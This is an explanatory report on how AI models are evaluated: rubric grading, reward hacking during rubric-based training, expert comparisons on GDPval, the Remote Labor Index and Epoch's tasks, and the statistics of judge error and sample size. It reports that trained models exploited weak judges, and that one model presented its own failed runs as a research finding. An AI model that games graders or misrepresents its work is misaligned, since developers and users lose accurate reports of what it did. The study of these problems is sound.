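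Listing what an answer should contain is also easier than listing what could go wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

### Training on rubric scores

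These gaps matter more when developers train models on rubric scores. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the judge or the rubric, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models checked the results. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run. With the strong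 judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

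HealthBench served as an outside check. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain, although its training score kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench and ended at 0.316.

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical model from the strong judge's run with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. The HealthBench score kept improving during this run, so a rubric score can rise while the answers look worse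 overall.

Models also gave the verdicts that didn't use a rubric, and human experts might disagree with them. But a bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because it would have helped the trained model. The experiment used one small model with one training run per condition, and its rubrics gave most of their weight to criteria that rewarded including something. It is good evidence that rubric training can go wrong in this way, but not that it usually does.

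*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which an independent measure of quality rose and then fell while the training score kept increasing. It leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step to make it harder for the model to rely on a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training. More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues found that training models on Health-SCORE's 29 general criteria improved their scores on separate rubrics that doctors had written for each question. However, this test still used rubrics, so it could also favor more complete answers.

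### What a rubric reveals

Defenders of rubrics can reply that most of these faults are visible only because the criteria are written down. Anyone can see that a rubric gives ten points for layout and three for cost, and change it. A judge that answers only "7 out of 10" may weigh layout just as heavily without anyone finding out. Feuer and colleagues' results support this argument as much as they undermine it, because without stated criteria there would have been nothing to compare the verdicts with.

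Written criteria can also make graders more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models rated the severity of errors in clinical notes without a rubric and agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair, given a written severity scale, reached 0.66. The change of models may account for some of the improvement.

Another advantage of rubrics is partial credit. If PaperBench had counted only complete replications, nearly every early attempt would have scored zero, and a model that wrote most of the code would have scored the same as one that wrote none. But credit for early steps can mislead. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. On that version, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test with the same set-up, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48).

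The most practical benefit is finding out what went wrong. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness. Where doctors had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. The total would not have shown whether the main problem was missing advice or dangerous advice, which need different remedies. Similarly, if a model's briefings for Reyes repeatedly failed the criterion on maintenance costs, the town could supply those figures with its next request.

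## What happens when experts grade complete professional work?

The town could also skip the rubric and ask an experienced adviser whether a model's briefing is as good as one a colleague would write. In several recent tests, people who know the job make roughly this comparison. The model receives a real request with its files and must produce the finished work. Such tasks are hard to score for all three reasons, because they mix many skills, require long or complicated files and allow many good solutions.

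### GDPval

OpenAI released the best-known of these tests, GDPval, in September 2025. Its name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay in which at least 60% of the work was digital, for a total of 44 occupations. To calculate the digital share, they used GPT-4o to classify tasks as digital or not, and weighted each task by its importance, relevance and frequency.

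Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product the professional made, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

Experts graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour. The team collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model and 13,860 for the seven models tested, or about seven years of full-time work for one person.

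Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. This figure includes ties, so a model whose work was equal in quality to the professionals' would score above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, for example, it would score 55%.

These scores are now out of date. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in October, used a model as the judge instead of experts. The 2025 study is still the most detailed account of how this kind of grading works.

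The grading was only partly blind. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style of the responses. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could grade it higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the work.

The graders also explained their choices. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and look at images of its files. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and it raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points. The model hadn't changed, so a GDPval score partly depends on how well someone sets the model up.

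GDPval also makes the work easier by putting everything the model needs to know in the prompt, whereas a new employee often has to find out what the job is. The models did worse when the team gave them less context. If the request for Ana Reyes's briefing left out her profession, the task would be harder and probably more typical.

### How close the automated grader came

OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. As on MT-Bench, the rate at which people agree with each other is not a ceiling for an automated grader. Leaving ties aside, a grader that always sided with most experts would agree with a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on how the experts' disagreements are spread over the comparisons. The automated grader could therefore be as much as 16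 points short of the best possible result. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts for grading.

### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, another test produced much less favorable results for the same generation of models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 complete freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. They bought most of them from the people who had done the work, who also supplied the client's brief, the input files, the price and the hours worked. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

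Evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. The model's work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. They then had evaluators judge the whole deliverable and explain their judgement in writing. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240.

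The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement when nearly every project fails. Two people who each pass 2.5% of projects at random will agree on 95% of them. The figure supports the conclusion that almost all the work was bad, but it doesn't show that evaluators agree on which few projects deserve to pass. Agreement on which projects should pass matters more as models improve. With a pass rate of 16%, chance agreement would be only 73%, so 94% would be much stronger evidence that evaluators agree on this.

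Several differences could explain why models approached parity on GDPval but failed almost completely on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval leans towards office documents, while many of the Index's freelance projects need 3D models, video or audio. The pass marks also differ, since a GDPval deliverable can win because the professional's version was mediocre, or lose and still be usable. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the reference, so prejudice against machine-made work could also lower the models' success rate.

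Length is a less likely explanation, although the freelance projects take about four times as long on average. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some that would take a person hours.

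The update also reported much higher pass rates. Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects (about 38), Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% (about 20) and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% (about 15). Some of the rise probably comes from a better set-up. Models could now operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours on a project, and a second agent criticised each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. All three models have since had successors, so these rates are no longer a good guide to the best systems.

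### An automated client

Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with a model judge that opened both sets of files in the relevant programs. The team adjusted the judge's pass mark until its pass rate on four earlier models was close to the human rate of 3.3%. It then applied the same pass mark to models the judge hadn't seen:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
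| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer choose between models, but its pass rate would lead a business to expect two or three times as much acceptable work as it would get.

One project shows how such an error can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI models are bad judges of such work because they still use the software poorly. Adjusting the judge on older AI models probably didn't help, since newer ones may produce faults that are harder to see.

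### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the group behind the ECI, has tested models on its own staff's work. The project began in February 2026, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, research project design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

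In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how models scored on rubrics of what Epoch expects from an employee. A model needs 100% before Epoch would hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, which Hong, Burnham and Bye consider a failure because Epoch would reject or revise every deliverable. They also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria may not mean doing 65% of the work, since models may meet mostly the easy criteria.

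The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

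A second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), followed on 17 November and again tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether a model passes also depends on whether it is judged as an employee or a contractor.

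A model can average 82% without finishing any task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time. Both models score zero when only complete successes count, so the 17-point gap between them appears only with partial credit.

In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. Researchers have measured the same self-preference in model judges. It matters in these tasks because a model that can't tell that its draft is worse is unlikely to improve it. The Center for AI Safety noticed similar optimism in its agents, so it added a separate critic.

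The result partly reflects how Epoch selects the tasks. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. "None met the standard on any task" is a fair description of the November test, but it leaves out work that Epoch had already removed because a model could usually do it.

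The test is also small. If all 11 October tasks count equally, a 50-point change on one of them moves the average by 4.5 points. The pass mark also reflects one employer's standards. A trading firm might have liked the crowded chart, and a newspaper might accept a summary that Epoch's researchers would send back. This helps someone deciding whether to use a model at Epoch, but it makes the percentages a poor estimate of how the models would do elsewhere.

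### What the human standard adds

Comparing a model's work with a professional's can show whether using the model would save time. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours and checking a model's attempt takes one hour. If 47.6% of attempts are good enough and the professional redoes the others from scratch, the average time falls to 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours. If only 2.5% are good enough, the average rises to 7.8 hours, which is longer than working without the model. Using the model saves time only if more than one attempt in seven is good enough.

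Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements and found that they could save time and money. My example assumes that the check catches every serious fault, which is optimistic for fluent writing. It also treats rejected drafts as worthless, which is pessimistic because many need only an hour or two of repair. Even this rough calculation can't be done from an Arena score or a benchmark index ranking, because neither includes a standard for acceptable work.

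Reyes's town could run a small test of this kind to see how its committee members judge a model's briefings against its advisers' work. It could take ten briefings that its advisers wrote in the past, give a model the same files and requests, and ask committee members to compare the versions without knowing who wrote each one. The briefings would need to be ones that aren't on the town's website, where a model might find and copy them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for a similar reason. If each comparison took an hour and three people made all ten, the test would take 30 hours of their time.

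### Different pictures of the same models

Evaluations available in November 2026 differed on whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra was the better model. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall but reported that human graders preferred GPT-6.2 Astra's interactive 3D scenes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields.

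| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work | 82% | 65% |
| Artificial Analysis' index | First | Second |
| 3D scenes rated by people | 1271 | 1318 |
| GDPx | Behind | First |

These results don't contradict each other. If the ratings use the usual 400-point scale, GPT-6.2 Astra's 47-point lead on 3D scenes means it would win about 57% of those comparisons, and it could still write worse research reports. Kan and colleagues call the same model bad at software engineering even though it leads their test overall, so a company that wants a model for programming and one that wants a model for chip design could reasonably choose differently.

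The makers of these tests also disagree about which work to include. GDPval chooses work according to the size of each sector. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, consider that a mistake, because they expect revenue from the most advanced models to come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. GDPx leaves out government and real estate. When it launched, the best model scored just 12%. Its choice of fields makes sense for tracking where the newest models will be worth their price, but is less useful to a town government, whose work it excludes.

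The grading method may also matter. Agents' Last Exam turns experts' completed projects from 55 occupations into tasks that a program can check without human judges, according to Dawn Song's announcement, quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on that test, but in the Remote Labor Index, where people judged the finished work, Fable 5 passed on 2.5 times as many projects as GPT-5.5. The projects and set-ups also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human judgement. Still, human judges can reject work for flaws that a program would miss unless someone had written a check for them, such as careless prongs on a ring design.

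## How much evidence does a comparison between two models need?

Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as Opus 4.8. Other projects would have given different counts, and a second attempt at the same projects might have too. Before treating such a gap as real, a reader needs to know how large a gap chance could produce and whether the grader treated both models alike.

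### Four sources of error

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the test happens to contain | More tasks |
| Which answer the model happened to give | More answers per task, or more tasks |
| Random variation in grading | More gradings per answer, more answers, or more tasks |
| Systematic grading error | A better grader, or a correction based on human labels |

If a test has n tasks, k answers per task and g gradings per answer, the variance of the average score is

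V_tasks/n + V_answers/(nk) + V_grading/(nkg),

where each V measures how much scores vary for that reason. More tasks shrink all three terms, but regrading the same answers shrinks only the last. Systematic error is missing from the formula because repetition doesn't reduce it.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole set. For a pass rate p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

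If a model passes 70% of 200 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 76%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. The interval covers random variation in answers and grading, since both affect which tasks pass, but it doesn't cover bias in the grader.

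The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Fable 5's lead of 7.5 points over Opus 4.8 on the Index's 240 projects has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real. Opus 4.8's lead of 2 points over GPT-5.5 has a margin of about 5 and could easily be chance.

This calculation wastes information when both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose model A passes 70% of 200 tasks and model B passes 64%:

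| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 116 | 24 |
| A fails | 12 | 48 |

If the two models' scores are treated as independent, the 6-point gap between them has a margin of error of 9.2 points. A paired comparison calculates the difference on each task, which is 1, 0 or −1, and then the standard error of those differences. This reduces the margin to 5.8 points, so the interval around the gap just excludes zero. Pairing helps because both models tend to fail the hard tasks and pass the easy ones, so the difficulty of the sample largely cancels out.

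Miller gives an invented example in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics test and trails it by about 3 points on two other tests. Chance could easily explain the two deficits, but not the lead on the mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions. Without margins of error, the scores would make this model look like the weaker one.

### Related questions count for less

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that each question is an independent draw. But reading tests often include many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding a term for the correlation between scores on questions in the same group.

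The adjustment can be large. When Miller applied it to results on DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

Rubrics create the same problem. HealthBench, for example, applies about ten criteria to each answer. An evaluator who treats each criterion as an independent test will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

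### How many tasks a small difference needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k)/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true differences between the models from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's answers to the same task. The first bracket is 2.8 for a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

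Detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks if ω² = 1/9 and each model's score on a task doesn't vary between answers. It takes about 3,900 tasks if that score has a variance of 1/6 for each model and each model answers every task once. Collecting more answers per task helps when tasks are scarce. With 198 tasks, going from one answer per model to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

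Miller advises against removing this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly two times in three. At temperature zero, it always gives its most likely answer, so it scores 100% on that question instead of 67%. The score varies less, but it no longer reflects how the model behaves when people use it.

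### How much judges vary between runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models grade the same outputs three times with the same prompt. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two sets of ratings. An alpha of 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3-32B's alpha was only 0.56, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

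A majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier's data also show that switching off random sampling doesn't make judges more accurate. They conclude that it makes judges less accurate, but the loss was at most 0.7 points and no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median rate was about 5%, but 28% of the pairs had a rate above 20%. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

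These figures are probably higher than usual, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs. Some of the flips therefore come from position bias. GPT-4o-mini, one of the same judges, flipped 8% of its verdicts in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026).

A flip rate of 13.6% shifts a leaderboard by less than 13.6 points, because some flips favour one model and some favour the other. Yagubyan describes this rate as about 14 incorrect outcomes on a 100-question benchmark. If every verdict on such a benchmark is a win or a loss, the noise from flips adds a standard error of at most 3.4 points to the win rate. Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error from all random sources together is 5 points.

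Regrading removes the noise slowly. The majority verdict from 11 gradings matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but on the less stable half of the pairs, even a majority of 15 matched it only 90% of the time.

### An audit that stopped a study

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a model can tell from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. They decided in advance how repeatable the judge's results had to be, and the judge fell short in both attempts. Their audit covers 52,988 request attempts, but the main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

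In the first attempt, the judge rated four solutions to each problem twice in the same session. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten candidates, and Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests without changes the next day. Only 78 rankings were the same, short of the required 99.

How stable a ranking appears depends very much on the measure. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and one swap anywhere makes the whole ranking count as changed. On the same 100 requests, the top choice stayed the same 95 times and 98.6% of pairs kept their order. Repeats within a day were no more stable than repeats a day apart, so an overnight change of model is unlikely to explain the differences. Zhu and Zhang's results fit a known feature of shared servers, which process requests in batches whose size slightly alters the arithmetic.

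They acknowledge that their task was a worst case. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The two closest ratings in a group typically differed by less than a billionth, while repeating a rating typically changed it by 0.007. In a simulation of up to 748,000 calls, extra sampling never met the standard. When two outputs are this close, the useful result is a tie, as it is when two votes can reverse a gap on Arena.

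### Consistency and alignment with people

Norman and colleagues found that a judge can give repeatable results and still be biased. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore test a judge's consistency before comparing its judgments with people's.

They rewrite the judge's prompt with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, then fit a statistical model to all the marks. The chance that the judge gives output j at least mark k under prompt version p is

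P(mark ≥ k) = σ(α_p(θ_j − β_pk)).

Each output has a single estimated quality θ across all prompts, while each prompt version has its own thresholds β and sharpness α. This separates real differences between outputs from the effects of prompt wording.

Choi and colleagues then calculate two measures of consistency. Prompt variation is how much the spread of quality within each mark changes between prompt versions, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in θ that comes from differences between outputs rather than from estimation error, and they accept values of at least 0.70.

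None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but not for coherence. Every judge's reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Better prompts can help. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of replies, detailed instructions cut its prompt variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason first cut the variation to 0.01.

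Consistent ratings from GPT-4o did not guarantee alignment with human ratings. For factual consistency, the estimated quality gap between GPT-4o's best- and worst-rated summaries was 1.89 times the corresponding gap in human ratings, so GPT-4o and people used the scale differently.

These measures can miss serious faults. A judge that scored outputs one mark higher after a typo could still have zero prompt variation if it sorted them into the same groups. Choi and colleagues' other measure of alignment compares the overall distributions of estimated quality, so a judge that ranked outputs in the opposite order from people could score well on it. Evaluators still need to compare the judge's verdicts with people's item by item. When Choi and colleagues did this, the correlations were only 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

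### Correcting a judge's known errors

Suppose people have labelled some answers that a judge also graded. The labels give the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of bad answers it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will report

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the misclassification formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

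θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With a judged pass rate of 70%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the true pass rate is 0.50/0.70, or 71%. The correction is small because the good answers that the judge rejects nearly balance the bad ones it accepts. If the judge is more lenient towards its own model family, and its specificity there is 0.7, the same judged rate implies a true rate of 0.40/0.60, or 67%. Two models with identical judged pass rates can therefore differ by almost 5 points in their true pass rates.

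An imperfect judge makes the gap between two models look smaller, even if its error rates are the same for both. It multiplies the true difference by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, so with J = 0.7, a 10-point lead appears as 7 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct win rates for the judge's errors in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's grades and its estimated error rates. They tested the method on six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought all six estimated win rates closer to the human ones, and the 95% intervals contained the human rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

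The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge does better than chance, and that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. The labelled answers can have a different pass rate from the rest, so evaluators can deliberately include extra failures among them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts with the human labels and uses the model grades to refine them:

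estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

Suppose people pass 68 of 100 randomly chosen answers, and the judge passes 66 of the same 100 and 70% of several thousand others. The labelled sample was apparently a little harder than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 68 + (70 − 66) = 72%. A version called PPI++ sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so an unreliable judge gets little weight. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, the best λ is about 0.68, and the estimate is 70.7%.

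This method needs a random sample of labelled answers from each model under test. The misclassification formula needs fewer labels because evaluators can reuse one set for many models, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests that assumption on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in points.

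| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw grades | Misclassification formula, shared labels | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53), and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. In mathematics, however, the shared correction gave a misleading result even though the difference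 in J was within the margin of error.

### How many human labels the correction saves

If people have to label answers anyway, an evaluator could just average their labels. The table shows how many human labels, used alone, would give as precise an estimate as 100 human labels combined with unlimited model grades. It assumes a true pass rate of 50% and a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers.

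| Judge's accuracy | Misclassification formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 16 | 116 |
| 80% | 56 | 156 |
| 90% | 178 | 278 |
| 95% | 426 | 526 |

The misclassification formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the model. It saves labels only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, and a true rate of 71%, 100 labels give as precise an estimate as about 91 labels without the judge if we use the misclassification formula, and about 191 if we use PPI++. PPI++ uses the labels for both purposes, which is why its figures are higher by 100.

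Published results suggest that model judges save a modest number of human labels when human preferences are close. With Lee and colleagues' formula, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would have beaten human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini would have on AlpacaEval, an easier task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes on arena comparisons. According to the table, a judge with that agreement rate would save about one label in seven with PPI++.

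*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared two correction methods on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone. However, the method that did better overall was less consistent across datasets.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A comparison should start with a small pilot that grades a few answers to each of perhaps 30 tasks, each answer a few times. The best way to divide the work among tasks, answers and gradings depends on how much each adds to the variation in scores, and the pilot gives a rough measure of this. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that they could not meet their standards.

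Tasks usually deserve the money before repeats do. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, and choosing the mix of questions and prompt wordings accordingly roughly halved the error. But new tasks can be expensive to write. If a task costs c_t and one graded answer from each model costs c_a, the best number of answers per model is

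k = √((c_t/c_a) × (V_answers/V_tasks)).

Suppose a task costs $24, a pair of graded answers costs $2, and the variances are those in Miller's example, 1/3 for answers and 1/9 for tasks. Then the best choice is k = 6 answers per model on each task, and $3,600 pays for 100 tasks with a margin of 8 points on the difference between the models. Spending the same money on 138 tasks with one answer per model gives a margin of 11 points. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing, the evaluator should use all of them once before repeating any.

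*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives typical prices of $5 per human judgement and one cent or less per model judgement. For $1,000, you could buy 200 human labels, enough to measure a pass rate of 71% to within 6.3 points. The same money could instead buy 192 human labels and 4,000 model grades, assuming the answers cost nothing to generate. Combining these with PPI++, using the judge from the worked example, would narrow the margin to 4.7 points. Comparing two models means splitting the labels between them.

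Repeat gradings are most useful on the answers where the judge's marks vary most, so *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* recommends concentrating them there. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices, since a small specialised judge may be more reliable in its own field than an expensive general one. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), rotating judges across tasks cut the variance of MT-Bench scores by 27% to 40% compared with using one randomly chosen judge, at the same cost.

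Ana Reyes's town could apply the same reasoning to its 30 hours of reading time. If three committee members all compare the same ten pairs of briefings and the majority prefers the model's version in eight of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. If each member instead reads ten different pairs and the model's version wins 24 of the 30, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.1% of the time. The second plan takes no more reading time, but it requires 30 old briefings.
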